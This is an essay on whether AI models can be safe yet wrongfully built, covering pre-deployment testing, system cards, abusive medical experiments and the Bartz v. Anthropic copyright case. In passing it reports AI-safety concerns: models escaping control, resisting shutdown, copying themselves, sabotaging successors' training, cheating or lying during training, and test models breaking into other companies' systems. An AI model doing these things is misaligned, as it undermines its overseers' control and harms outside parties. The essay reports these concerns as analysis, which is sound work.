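# When an AI model is safe enough to deploy but was wrongly built

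## What a decision to deploy examines, and what it leaves out

Development legitimacy concerns whether a developer built an AI model lawfully and with due respect for the people affected by building it, regardless of what the finished model does. Development here means collecting data, training, labelling, testing, internal use and anything else done to a model before release. Deployment means making the model available to users outside the company. Before deployment, the largest developers test whether a model could help someone make a weapon or break into a computer network, and they publish the results. A model can pass those tests even if its developer copied pirated books to train it, processed personal data without a legal basis, or harmed the people who labelled the data or who live beside the data centre. Developers mostly face these objections through lawsuits and data protection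 authorities, often after the model is on sale.

### How a model reaches the public

A large language model is a program that computes, for any stretch of text, how likely each possible next token is, where a token is a word or a piece of one. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of who is accountable for the harms such models cause, gives this probability as P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), the probability of token number t given every token before it. Training adjusts billions of internal numbers, called weights, until these probabilities fit the training text. If a passage occurs often enough in that text, the model may give each of its tokens such a high probability that a user can get the model to reproduce the whole passage, which researchers call memorisation.

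The developer starts by collecting text. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, lists public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. A crawler, a program that copies web pages in bulk, gathers the internet data. The developer removes duplicates, filters the rest and trains the model to predict what remains, a stage called pretraining. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant. People write sample answers, or compare two answers and mark the better one, and the developer adjusts the model's weights towards what they preferred. Data workers do much of this work, and developers usually hire them through outside platforms.

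Anthropic tests a model during training, using snapshots taken along the way and a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, which lets testers measure what the model can do when nothing makes it refuse. Staff may already be using the model by then. Anthropic opened an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to internal use on 24 February 2026, after a review of the model's alignment, meaning how closely it behaves as its developer intends. The system card, a developer's summary of a model's tests, safeguards and training, came out six weeks later, on 7 April, according to *Overview*, an online guide to the card.

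Outside testers tend to get access to a model late in its development. SecureBio, which studies biological risks, gives the dates for one recent model in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). It received access from OpenAI on 26 October, sent preliminary findings on 30 October, got updated versions on 6 November and delivered its final report on 13 November. OpenAI released the model on 17 November. An early variant, with the separate filters for biology switched off, rarely refused requests in SecureBio's test on evading screening. When SecureBio reported this, OpenAI responded with a new variant that refused every request.

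METR, which measures what AI systems can do, had ten business days to test Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 before the model's release in September (METR, 2026). It sent the model tasks through a programming interface to find out whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. It did not try to verify compliance with Anthropic's own thresholds and did not assess the model's alignment.

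The judgement that a model is safe enough therefore comes late, long after the data was collected and once the money for training is spent. OpenAI could fix a missing refusal within the three weeks of SecureBio's test. Unlawfully copied books are harder to deal with at that point, because removing them cleanly would mean training again from the start. Testers in SecureBio's or METR's position would also be unlikely to discover the copying. They can find out what a model does by sending it prompts, but the evidence of where its text came from, or what its data workers earned, is in download logs, contracts and payrolls.

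### What the safety frameworks cover

Developers make the judgement under a safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous abilities the company tests for and what it does when it finds them. Anthropic issued its first in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, that version committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level of ability. Anthropic rewrote the policy substantially in February 2026. The current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic's reason is that if a careful developer paused alone, less careful ones would set the pace.

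The policy covers catastrophic risks, which Anthropic defines as harms on the scale of existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. A model reaches one threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make a known type of chemical or biological weapon. It reaches a higher one if it can do the work of the few specialists needed to make a new weapon. A further threshold applies to models that could carry out sabotage in places that rely on them heavily. Anthropic thinks the most likely place for now is an AI company, where a model used internally might tamper with the training of its successors.

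Anthropic also sets a numerical threshold for models that automate AI research. The threshold is met if progress runs at double its usual rate and automation plausibly accounts for much of the increase. Doubling the rate means making two ordinary years' progress in one, so if an ordinary year multiplies effective computing power by 9, a doubled year multiplies it by 9 × 9, or 81. Whether a model meets the threshold is still partly a matter of judgement. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, disputes Anthropic's finding that its November model fell short, citing a METR estimate that AI was already speeding up research inside the company about 1.9 times. Mowshowitz writes of such assessments in general, "A bunch of data is gathered, and then we vibe", but adds that the decisions are good most of the time.

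A developer can still release a model that crosses a threshold, but the release calls for safeguards: filters that block dangerous requests, checks on who may use an unrestricted version, and security against theft of the weights. Anthropic judged that Fable 5.1 could help with known weapons and released it with such filters. OpenAI takes a similar approach under its Preparedness Framework. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), OpenAI rated and launched GPT-6.2 Astra as "Critical" for cybersecurity and "High" both for biology and chemistry and for AI self-improvement. The headings of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) follow those categories, with further sections on safeguards and on use of the model inside OpenAI.

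*The Conscience Fallacy* (Singhal, 2026) compares Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework with the policies of OpenAI and Anthropic and finds that they track misuse in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, along with the danger that a model escapes human control. Google DeepMind, for instance, considers models that might interfere with their operators' ability to direct or shut them down. OpenAI studies whether a model could copy itself and obtain the resources to keep running.

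Nothing in that comparison concerns copyright, consent, wages or electricity. Anthropic's policy does cover training data, but to protect against a model with bad values. The company plans to log all its critical development work and have AI search the logs for, among other things, training data inconsistent with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's published statement of the values it wants the model to have. That search would not flag a stolen chemistry textbook if its contents were unobjectionable.

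There is a fair case for keeping the frameworks narrow. People deciding whether a model could help start a pandemic need to know biology, and reviewing book licences would distract them. Copyright owners and employees can go to court. Anthropic makes roughly this case when it writes that it wants its policy to focus on its central measures and will meet other legal duties in separate documents. But GovAI notes that the frameworks have served as a foundation for laws on advanced AI in California, New York and the European Union. Whatever companies leave out of their voluntary policies may therefore also be missing from the law, although the EU has added duties on copyright.

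### One system card, counted by the page

Anthropic published the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026. It is more than 200 pages long, and its table of contents roughly shows how much attention each topic gets.

| Subject | Pages | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous abilities, safeguards, conduct as an agent, alignment | 14–138 | 125 pages |
| Possible harm to the model itself ("model welfare") | 139–165 | 27 pages |
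| General abilities, such as coding and science | 166–205 | 40 pages |
| Training data and process | 11 | part of one page |
| Data workers | 12 | one paragraph |
| Energy, water or emissions | none | no heading |

Of the 192 pages between the introduction and the appendix, 165 cover what the model does or can do. On data, Anthropic writes that its crawler follows website owners' published instructions and does not access password-protected pages, and that the company conducts "due diligence on the training data we use". It does not name any dataset or say what the diligence consists of. The subheadings of a later section, "Training data review", concern the model's behavior during training, specifically whether it remarked that something was grading it and whether it cheated or lied to earn a better score. None of them concerns provenance, the record of where data came from and on what terms.

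In a two-sentence paragraph on data workers, Anthropic states that it works only with platforms that share its belief in fair pay and safe workplaces, and that it writes wellness standards for these workers into its contracts. It does not give pay rates, the countries involved or the number of workers.

In its 27 pages on model welfare, Anthropic considers whether development might wrong the model. It interviewed the model about its circumstances, looked for signs of distress during training, and reports that the model quite consistently says it would not consent to training that shapes its reports about itself. This makes an odd comparison with the coverage of workers, because nobody knows whether a model can suffer, whereas a person who reads violent text for a living certainly can. Page counts are a crude measure, since interviews and graphs take up more room than a pay policy, but a table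 of wages by country would fit on half a page.

Other recent cards are much the same. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the section on data and training starts on page 6 and ends by page 7, while the tests of behaviour and dangerous abilities run from there past page 71. The summary in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 opens with the same kinds of test as the card from three weeks earlier. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the release of Fable 5.1's successor on 9 November. Mowshowitz reviewed the new card and found no meaningful differences between its training section and earlier ones.

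### Safety, legality and legitimacy

Researchers have catalogued the harms that the cards leave out. In *LLM Harms*, Chen, Atkinson and colleagues (2025) narrowed 1,986 records to 200 and sorted the harms by when they occur. They divide those that occur before deployment into three classes. Training-data harms include privacy violations, the use of material without consent, and the carrying over of historical biases. Environmental and resource harms include energy use, carbon emissions and hardware manufacture. Labour harms include the exploitation of data workers, the working conditions of researchers, and the concentration of resources that shuts universities out. Chaturvedi and colleagues, drawing on 122 studies, list nearly the same harms for this stage: leaked or memorised private data, environmental damage and exploitative labelling work. Neither list includes damage that a model does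 to outsiders while its developer is testing it, though in 2026 models under test broke into other companies' systems.

Harming people is also different from wronging them. Carbon emissions from a lawful power station are a harm that many people share, but it is hard to name a person with a complaint against the developer in particular. Conversely, someone who copies a diary without permission wrongs the diarist even if no one ever reads the copy.

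Safety, legality and development legitimacy are different criteria. Under the international standard that Singhal cites, something is safe if it carries no intolerable risk. The size of a risk depends on how likely a harm is and how bad it would be, so safety concerns what may still happen. Legality depends on whether someone broke a law that applied at that time and place, and it can concern any stage, including the sale of a model that its developer built impeccably. Development legitimacy concerns only how the model was built, and it includes more than whether that work was legal. A company that pays data workers the legal minimum for traumatic work, and gives them no support, may break no law and still fail to treat them with due respect. A model built entirely from licensed text by well-paid staff can still be unsafe if it explains how to culture a dangerous virus.

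Singhal thinks the frameworks do not even establish safety. Developers measure a model against limits they wrote themselves, which Singhal considers closer to security, the enforcement of an owner's rules, than to safety. Singhal would trace responsibility for a model's failures to the people who supplied its data, ranked its answers and set its limits. The argument is useful because it draws attention to those people, but its purpose is to determine who should answer when a model fails. A data worker or an author can have a complaint against the developer even if the model never fails.

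Chaturvedi and colleagues also argue for looking at the whole life of a model because harms accumulate, and one that nobody deals with at an early stage comes back at a later one. This is clearly true of memorised personal data, but not of unpaid wages, which never appear in a model's output. If the return of harms were the only reason to examine development, unpaid wages would again be overlooked.

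### Three ways a wrong can stand to the finished model

In a hypothetical example, a model called Heron stays below every threshold for weapons, cyber-attacks, sabotage and automated research. Outside testers spend two weeks with it and find no reason to block its deployment.

A wrong done in building a model can remain in it. Heron's crawler copied several thousand letters that a clinic had left on an unprotected server. One letter appeared in the training data hundreds of times, and the duplicate filter missed it because each copy had a different date. Anyone who types the letter's opening line into Heron gets the rest, including the patient's name and diagnosis. Each person who does this exposes the patient again, and the company made that possible by releasing Heron.

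Wrongdoing in building a model can also make it more dangerous. Heron's developer trained it on laboratory notebooks that a contractor had stolen from a vaccine maker. This raised its score on questions about growing viruses by a fifth, though the score stayed below the threshold. The vaccine maker is the victim of the theft, but the added danger is to strangers. Safety testers will notice the higher score but not the theft, because the same notebooks would have raised the score just as much if the developer had bought them.

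The wrong may also have been complete before release. Forty data workers spent eight months reading accounts of violent assaults so that Heron could learn to recognise them. The company had promised them counselling and overtime pay and provided neither. It still profits from their labels, which shaped Heron's weights. But the same labels from well-treated workers would have produced the same weights, so no test of Heron could reveal how the workers were treated.

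One act can fit more than one of these descriptions. A developer's download of a pirated book is over in a few seconds, but passages from the book may stay in the model for as long as the model exists.

The important questions in such a case are what the wrong was and who suffered it, whether any of it remains in the finished model, whether a safety assessment would have detected it, and whether any remedy reached the model.

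A safety assessment of Heron would reveal the clinic letter only if somebody tried to extract personal data, and the contents list of Anthropic's September card has no heading for memorisation or privacy. The assessment would detect the effect of the notebooks but not their origin, and would reveal nothing about the data workers. A filter could block the letter but would leave it in the weights. A court could order the company to pay the overtime it owes, but Heron would stay on sale as before. A regulator could go further and issue a model deletion order, which requires a company to destroy a model because of how it obtained the data. That would protect the patient from anyone who uses Heron, but the forty workers would still be owed their overtime.

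## Medical data from abusive experiments: does a wrongful origin count against a useful result?

Doctors have disagreed since the 1940s about whether to use medical results obtained by abusing people. The best-known dispute concerns experiments in which Nazi doctors froze prisoners at the Dachau concentration camp. Another concerns cells that a hospital took from Henrietta Lacks, a cancer patient, in 1951. Medicine now has rules for such results, including one that can keep a drug off the market because of how its maker tested it.

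### The Dachau hypothermia data

In 1942 the German air force was losing pilots who came down alive in the North Sea and then died of cold. It wanted to know how long a man could survive in the water and how to warm him afterwards. According to the physiologist Robert Pozos, in *Nazi Hypothermia Research*, a team that included the doctor Sigmund Rascher put prisoners into a tank of water at between 2.3 °C and 12 °C, some naked and some in flying suits. The team recorded their temperature, heartbeat and blood chemistry as they lost consciousness, then tried to revive them with blankets, heated sleeping bags, hot baths and other methods, and found that hot baths worked best. A US Army report counted 107 experiments and at least 13 deaths, but one of Rascher's assistants estimated that 80 to 90 of some 300 prisoners died.

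Leo Alexander, the army doctor who wrote that report in 1945, recommended that American rescue services adopt hot-water rewarming immediately. By 1988 researchers had drawn on or cited Nazi data in at least 45 articles, most of them about hypothermia, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Can Evil Beget Good?*. One of these researchers, the Canadian biologist John Hayward, used the Dachau figures to test survival suits for fishing boats. Pozos could safely cool volunteers by only about 2 °C and wanted to know what happens at lower body temperatures. In 1988 he asked publicly whether he could use the Dachau data. Arnold Relman, editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, refused to publish the data with Pozos's comments, according to Cohen's *The Ethics Of Using Medical Data From Nazi Experiments*.

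Relman thought nobody could trust results from such investigators, and in May 1990 the journal published evidence for this view. Berger (1990) reviewed the Dachau experiments in *Nazi Science* and found no orderly protocol, inadequate methods and signs of falsified data. Cohen describes a discrepancy that Alexander had already noticed. Rascher's official report gave the time to death as 53 to 100 minutes, but his laboratory records gave 80 minutes to five or six hours. Berger, a Boston surgeon who had survived the Holocaust, said at the time that the data "cannot advance science or save human lives", according to an obituary by the news agency JTA.

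In an editorial in the same issue, Marcia Angell, the journal's executive editor, argued that journals should reject unethical research whatever its scientific merit. She reasoned that scientists would have less reason to do unethical research if journals published only ethical work. She also wanted to protect the principle that research subjects come before results, and to show the public that scientists do not treat science as the highest measure of a civilisation.

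Pozos still defends the data as science. Two of Rascher's colleagues were trained physiologists. The cooling curves of prisoners who survived matched those of American pilots rescued from cold water, and later experiments on volunteers confirmed that warming a patient with another person's body works poorly. But these checks cover only degrees of cooling that people survived. Nobody can check the data on lethal cooling, the only part that ethical research could not replace. Pozos also concedes that most of the findings had already come from animal experiments, and that the Germans could have learned most of the rest by cooling volunteers slightly.

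Unreliable data can also mislead doctors. Rascher's team thought that the continued fall in body temperature after a rescue might cause dangerous heart rhythms. Mydske and Thomassen (2020), in *Is prehospital use of active external warming dangerous for patients*, suggest that this idea survived the criticism of the experiments, and many later papers warned against applying heat to patients outside hospital. They screened 2,302 articles and found no evidence of acceptable quality that such warming is dangerous. A surgeon in Napoleon's army had already given the same warning, so the fear did not come only from Dachau.

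Berger (1994), in *Ethics in scientific communication*, concluded that scientists should check the quality of such data before asking ethicists whether to use them. That order is sensible, but it leaves open whether to use data that pass the check. The American Medical Association (AMA) took up that question in a 1998 report, reproduced in its *Release of Data from Unethical Experiments* (2022), and accepted that unethical experiments can produce sound results.

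### Henrietta Lacks's cells

Doctors at Johns Hopkins took cells from Henrietta Lacks's tumour without her consent or her family's knowledge. *Can There be Art Without an Artist?* (2022) recounts that the cells, known as HeLa, never stopped dividing, and that scientists used them in developing the polio vaccine, chemotherapy and cloning. Hospitals commonly took tissue this way at the time, and the doctors may have broken no law, but they did not treat Lacks as someone with a say in the matter.

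In 2021 Lacks's estate sued Thermo Fisher Scientific, a laboratory supplier that sold HeLa cells. The estate claimed unjust enrichment, meaning that the company had kept a benefit that in fairness belonged to someone else. Thermo Fisher argued that the estate had sued too late. The two sides settled in August 2023 on confidential terms, and laboratories went on using the cells.

The cells also contain Lacks's DNA, much of which her descendants share. In 2013 researchers published the HeLa genome without asking the family, which risked revealing medical information about living people. The US National Institutes of Health then agreed to control access to the genome and gave family members seats on the group that reviews requests. Doctors took the cells in 1951, but the cells could still expose the family, much as Heron could still expose the clinic's patient.

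### Arguments about using the results

The case for using such data starts from the premise that a result's truth and usefulness do not depend on how it was discovered. If doctors should also use true information that will save lives, they should use a life-saving result whatever its origin. Cohen imagines a surgeon who murders a patient to obtain a heart. Another patient will die without a transplant, so throwing the heart away would only add a second death. The bioethicist Arthur Caplan, who lost relatives in the camps, wrote in 1988 that "the prevention of a death outweighs the protection of a memory". *The ‘Ethical’ COVID-19 Vaccine is the One that Preserves Lives* extends the point to vaccine research with cell lines from aborted foetuses, arguing that using the results of past unethical research is required if the benefits are great enough.

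Farahani and Janhonen (2024), in *Indignity of Nazi data*, answer that critics object to the act of using the data, which can be wrong even if the numbers are morally neutral. The premise that using the data would save lives is also often doubtful. Cohen accepts that the Dachau data are less certain to save anyone than a healthy heart is. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency considered Nazi data on phosgene, a poisonous gas used to make plastics and pesticides. The agency's head, Lee Thomas, banned their use within three days of receiving a letter of concern from 22 agency scientists. Cohen objects that people living near the factories bore the risk of that decision. But the agency also had animal experiments and records of workers exposed by accident, and Cohen admits that the Nazi figures might not have changed its estimates. The argument for using such data is strongest when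 the benefit is nearly certain and nothing else can provide it.

Opponents often appeal to complicity. They argue that anyone who knowingly builds on a wrong shares in it, and that a researcher who chooses the Dachau data knows how Rascher got them. The first premise is too strong, because a researcher today cannot help cause a crime committed in 1942. Farahani and Janhonen reply that complicity has weaker forms, such as flattering a wrongdoer or failing to denounce the wrong. It also comes in degrees. On the Catholic view they describe, a scientist who works with a cell line from an aborted foetus is closer to the wrong than a patient who accepts the resulting vaccine. A researcher who condemns the experiments in print at least cannot be accused of silence, so the argument supports disclosure better than it supports a ban. It would be much harder to answer if the researcher had commissioned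 the experiments or was still paying the people who ran them.

Angell's argument about incentives does not depend on complicity. People are more likely to do wrong if they expect to benefit, and having their results accepted is a benefit, so refusing the results should reduce future wrongdoing. Rascher is a poor example, because he wanted money, a new apartment and Himmler's favour, none of which depended on foreign journals. But a refusal is meant to deter scientists working now, and it does so only if they expect to be caught. Suppose a company saves $10 million by skipping consent and ethical review in a trial, and would have to spend $30 million to repeat the trial properly if caught. If inspectors catch one such trial in five, the expected loss is $6 million, so cheating is still profitable. It becomes unprofitable if they catch one in two, because the expected loss rises to $15 million.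 Any deterrent effect must also be weighed against the harm to patients who go without a useful result.

Another objection, based on respect, is that Rascher used the prisoners as a means without their consent, and anyone who uses the data does so again. If we owe it to victims not to use them in this way, we should leave the data alone. But victims and their relatives disagreed about using the data. One Dachau survivor had two friends who went through Rascher's procedures, and he wrote in 1988 that he saw no reason not to use the results. A man whose grandmother died in a camp challenged researchers to read the data beside photographs of the torture. Some supporters say that using the data gives the deaths a meaning, but Farahani and Janhonen object that the worth of a life does not depend on its usefulness to research.

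Farahani and Janhonen find a better answer in the philosopher Quinn, who links dignity to control over one's own life. Quinn would replace a general ban with a right for the victims, or those who represent them, to control the data. Lacks's family has a limited version of that right over the HeLa genome. Such a right is harder to arrange for prisoners whose relatives also died or whose descendants disagree. Farahani and Janhonen propose a UNESCO board, including victims' representatives, that would approve each use and require a minimum expected gain in years of healthy life.

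The Lacks estate's claim rests on the principle that whoever profits from a wrong owes something to its victim. The doctors wronged Lacks by taking her cells, and Thermo Fisher profited from them. The company did not take the cells itself, and most of us have also benefited from them, through vaccines, without owing the family a payment. But a company that sells the cells knowing their history is in a different position from a child who receives a polio vaccine. Much of the cells' value came from decades of work by other people, but the company can pay a share of its profits without claiming that Lacks created all of that value. The duty would be to pay, so a laboratory could meet it without destroying any cells.

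### Rules for journals and drug regulators

Under the AMA's rule, doctors should "virtually never" publish data from cruel experiments such as those at Dachau. The rule allows an exception if rigorous analysis has validated the data, no other such data exist, and people would certainly die without the knowledge. Authors and editors must then disclose how the experimenters obtained the data, justify the use and pay respect to the victims. According to Berger's findings, the Dachau data fail the first condition. The AMA's 1998 report gives a Nazi-era anatomical atlas as an example of a source that no longer meets the second, because modern photographs and computer models teach better.

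Under the World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki, first adopted in 1964, journals should not accept reports of research that violates its principles, which include informed consent and review by an ethics committee. *Ethics and Editors*, by Brackbill and Hellegers, cites a survey reported in 1966 in which most medical journal editors did not regard checking for ethical conduct as their responsibility.

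Later editors accepted the responsibility but have not always agreed with critics about what it requires. Carome (2016), in *Outrage of the Month*, accuses the *New England Journal of Medicine* of breaking its own policy by publishing a trial of working hours for trainee surgeons. Hospitals in one group limited first-year trainees to 16 hours in a row, while some in the other group worked 28 or more. An administrator had decided that this was not research on human subjects, so the ethics board never reviewed it. Carome argues that publication encouraged other researchers to do the same. The journal replied that the trial was ethical. *Nazi science* (1991), a letter to the journal, objected even to Berger's article because it published the data that the journal was supposed to ban. It is hard to see how Berger could have shown readers that the data were bad without publishing them.

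Drug regulators have more power than editors, because a company cannot sell a new drug without their approval. Companies run many trials abroad without advance oversight by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Since 2008, the FDA has accepted such a trial as support for an application only if the investigators followed good clinical practice and the agency can inspect the data on site if necessary. Good clinical practice is a set of standards meant to make results credible and protect participants. It includes informed consent and review by an independent ethics committee.

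Suppose a company tests a blood pressure drug abroad on 600 patients. It measures everything accurately but never tells the patients that they are in a trial. The FDA would not normally accept that trial as support. If the company had no other adequate evidence, the drug would stay off the American market, even though the pills are chemically identical to those an ethical trial would have used. The FDA would still examine the data, which makes sense, because they might show that the drug damages the liver. The company could also run a proper trial and apply again, because the wrongdoing counts against the drug only by making the first trial unacceptable as support.

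Developers' safety frameworks, which do not deal with consent or pay, have no equivalent condition.

### How far the comparison with AI models goes

Some writers on AI have drawn this comparison. *Can There be Art Without an Artist?* treats the HeLa dispute as a warning about image generators trained on artists' work. Lacks and the artists both supplied material that others made valuable without asking their permission. *Human participants in AI research* (2023) starts from the Nazi experiments and the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials followed Black men with syphilis without telling them their diagnosis. It applies the research ethics that came out of those cases to people who take part in AI research. Those ethics fit data workers well, since a company knows whom it is paying, can ask for their informed consent and can avoid exposing them to unnecessary suffering.

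But Rascher's team killed people, which is far worse than downloading a pirated novel and depriving its author of a sale or a licence fee. Cohen suggests that the worse the experiment, the more important the purpose must be to justify using its results. By that standard, a fairly ordinary benefit might justify using a model trained on copied books but could never justify using the Dachau data.

People also disagree about whether some of the AI cases involve a wrong. No serious participant in the Dachau debate defended the experiments, but courts and scholars are still arguing about whether training on a copyrighted book without permission is lawful or fair. The AMA's 1998 report recommends careful review rather than an automatic ban for experiments in "grey zones" of ethical conduct. Much AI training data belongs in that category, but such a review is impossible if the developer hides its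 sources.

The number of people involved also matters. The Lacks family could sit on a committee, but a large training set contains the writing of millions of people, most of whom don't know they are in it and each of whom contributed very little. Quinn's proposal would need some collective body to represent them. Payment is easier to organise than consent, and Anthropic's settlement with authors over pirated books, like Thermo Fisher's settlement, left the product in use.

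Tainted material is also harder to remove from an AI model. A doctor writing a review can leave out the Dachau figures, and a drug company can repeat a trial without changing the drug. The nearest equivalent for a developer is to train a new model on other data, which is why regulators sometimes order a company to delete the old model.

The case against use is stronger for AI than it was for the Dachau data in two respects. First, the AMA's exception covers knowledge that will save lives and is unavailable any other way, and few developers could say that of a general-purpose chatbot. Second, deterrence is more realistic. The SS shot Rascher in 1945, so no journal's decision could have affected him. AI companies release new models every few months, and the treatment of one model can change how they collect data for the next.

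## Pirated books and a model that was kept: Bartz v. Anthropic

Anthropic downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books in 2021 and 2022. In 2025 it agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over them, the largest settlement ever in a copyright class action. The company did not have to alter or withdraw any model. The case, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, also produced one of the first American rulings on whether a developer may train a language model on books without permission. The judge decided that the training was legal but did not justify building a library of pirated copies.

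### How Anthropic obtained the books

Judge William Alsup's *Order on Fair Use* (2025), issued in the US District Court for the Northern District of California, describes how Anthropic obtained pirated books. Anthropic could have bought books from the start, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted to avoid a "legal/practice/business slog". In early 2021 co-founder Ben Mann downloaded Books3, a collection of 196,640 books that he knew were pirated. That June, he downloaded at least five million copies from Library Genesis (LibGen), a shadow library (a website that distributes pirated books). In July 2022 Anthropic downloaded at least two million more from another shadow library, the Pirate Library Mirror (PiLiMi). The company later became less keen to train on pirated books, for legal reasons, but it kept the files.

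In February 2024 Anthropic hired Tom Turvey, who had run partnerships for Google's book-scanning project, to obtain "all the books in the world". Turvey asked major publishers about licences for AI training, then let the conversations lapse. His team instead spent many millions of dollars buying millions of printed books, often second-hand. Contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away.

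The scans and the pirated files went into one research library, from which engineers picked books for training. They made a working copy of each chosen book, removed page numbers and other clutter, turned the text into tokens, and copied those tokens repeatedly during training. The authors argued that each finished model also held a compressed copy of the books, because it had memorised them almost word for word. Alsup assumed this was true. But Anthropic had put filters between the model and its users, and the authors did not allege that Claude had ever given anyone a copy of their work.

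The novelist Andrea Bartz and two non-fiction writers, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson, sued in August 2024. Their lawyers write in *Notice of Motion and Motion for Final Approval of Settlement* (Nelson, Geman and colleagues, 2026) that Anthropic did not disclose the LibGen and PiLiMi downloads until just before the main arguments in court. By the end, the lawyers had obtained more than 80,000 documents, and the two sides had questioned 20 witnesses under oath.

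A safety tester with access only to the unfiltered model might have extracted a page of one of Bartz's novels. The tester could not have told from the page whether Anthropic had copied a pirated file or a printed book, because the company had both.

### Training, scanning and keeping pirated copies

Fair use is a defence in US copyright law that allows some copying without permission. Judges weigh four factors: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the defendant copied, and the effect on the work's market or value. Under the first factor, they ask whether the use is transformative, which roughly means it serves a new purpose instead of replacing the original.

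Anthropic argued that it had put the books to only one use, training, and that everything else was a step towards it. The authors replied that building a permanent library was a use of its own. Alsup agreed, and he considered separately whether Anthropic could digitize books it had bought.

Alsup found training "quintessentially transformative". The developer copies books to map statistical relationships between pieces of text, so that the model can write something new. He compared this to a person who reads many books, remembers them and later writes in a style that blends the best of them. An author can charge that person for a copy of the book, but not each time the person recalls it.

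The authors had a better argument about the amount copied. Anthropic had copied whole books, and it could have trained its models without theirs, for instance by paying staff to write examples of good prose. Alsup accepted that it could have, but held that the copying only had to be reasonably necessary, and that it was, because training requires billions of words. He also counted in Anthropic's favor that none of the copied text had reached the public.

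The authors predicted that language models would cause an explosion of competing books on the market. Alsup assumed they were right but held that it made no difference. He reasoned that teaching schoolchildren to write well would also produce competing books, and that copyright does not protect authors from competition. He also gave no weight to the licences publishers might have sold for training, because copyright owners have no right to charge for a fair use.

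Scanning was lawful for a narrower reason. Anthropic owned the printed books and could keep or destroy them. It replaced each one with a single file, which saved space and made the text searchable, and there was no evidence that it had shared the files outside the company. The scanning would have been fair use even if Anthropic had never trained a model on the files.

The pirated library had no such justification. Each download took the place of a copy Anthropic could have bought. Alsup did not accept that training explained the whole collection, because the company kept files it had decided never to use for training, and hundreds of engineers could copy them for other purposes. Buying some of the same books later did not cancel the infringement, though it might reduce the damages.

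| Factor | Copies for training | Scans of purchased books | Pirated library copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the use | Favours fair use | Favours fair use | Against |
| Nature of the books | Against | Against | Against |
| Amount copied | Favours fair use | Favours fair use | Against |
| Effect on the market | Favours fair use | Neutral | Against |
| Result | Fair use | Fair use | Not fair use |

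The same model could therefore rest on lawful training and unlawful acquisition. Copyright law regulates acts of copying, and Anthropic copied each book many times. Mann downloading a novel from LibGen in June 2021 and an engineer later copying the file into a training set were two acts with different purposes, and Alsup judged them separately. He took this approach from an older case about the oil company Texaco, whose researchers photocopied scientific articles. The company had paid for the copies in its central library, the photocopies in researchers' offices infringed copyright, and copies for use in the laboratory might have been fair. Anthropic argued against this approach, but Alsup thought its argument would excuse any hidden step toward an exciting product.

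Alsup held that training on "the books at issue" was fair use, and those books included pirated copies. Nelson and colleagues describe this ruling more narrowly, as one about purchased and scanned books.

Alsup did not decide whether a developer could lawfully download a pirated book, train on it at once and then delete it. He strongly doubted that anyone could justify this when the book was on sale, but he based his decision on Anthropic having kept the files. Another developer could still argue that its downloads were simply part of training.

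### Harm to the market: Kadrey and Ross

That argument succeeded two days later in *Kadrey v. Meta*, in the same court. Thirteen authors had sued Meta for training its Llama models on books from shadow libraries. Judge Vince Chhabria treated the downloads as part of the training because that was their purpose, and ruled for Meta on fair use. He left open a separate claim that Meta had shared pirated files with others while downloading them.

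Chhabria's reasoning on the market was much less friendly to developers than Alsup's. He rejected the comparison with schoolchildren, because no pupil gives millions of other people the means to produce competing books almost instantly. A model can damage the market for a book by flooding it with similar ones, even if it never reproduces a sentence. Chhabria expected this harm, known as market dilution, to often defeat a claim of fair use. Meta won because these authors had offered almost no evidence of it. The ruling applied only to them because they had not sued on behalf of a class.

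Suppose a romance novelist sells 10,000 books a year, and sales fall to 7,000 once readers can buy cheap romances written by a model. None of the new books copies the novelist's plots or sentences. Alsup would treat the 3,000 lost sales as ordinary competition, but under Chhabria's reasoning they could decide the case if the novelist proved that the model caused them. The piracy in *Bartz* was complete before Anthropic had sold anything. By contrast, on Chhabria's view a developer's right to train a model depends partly on how the finished model affects the market, which someone could try to forecast before release.

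In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, the start-up Ross had used material from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters's legal research service, to train a rival tool for finding court opinions. Judge Stephanos Bibas rejected Ross's fair use defence in February 2025. The plaintiffs in *Bartz* relied on that decision, but Alsup noted that Bibas had twice stressed that Ross's tool was not generative AI, the kind that writes new content. Ross's tool did the same job as Westlaw, so the copying was not transformative. Alsup thought that a tool trained to write new legal text would be closer to Claude.

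The Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit ruled in the *Ross* case on 29 September 2026. Its opinion outranks Bibas's and binds trial courts in the Third Circuit, which includes Delaware. Courts in California, where authors sued Anthropic and Meta, do not have to follow it.

### The terms of the settlement

In July 2025 Alsup allowed the authors to represent everyone who owned the rights to certain books in the LibGen and PiLiMi downloads. A book qualified only if it had an ISBN or an Amazon product number and was registered with the US Copyright Office in time. Alsup left out Books3 because its poor catalogue data made the titles hard to identify. He had set the trial for 1 December. Anthropic asked an appeals court to review the class decision, but on 25 August, before the court had ruled on that request, the two sides agreed to settle.

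Under the *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2025), Anthropic pays $1.5 billion in four instalments over two years. It would have owed another $3,000 for each book beyond 500,000, but the final list had 482,460. Each listed book earns the same amount, which its copyright owners divide. For most books, the default is an even split between author and publisher.

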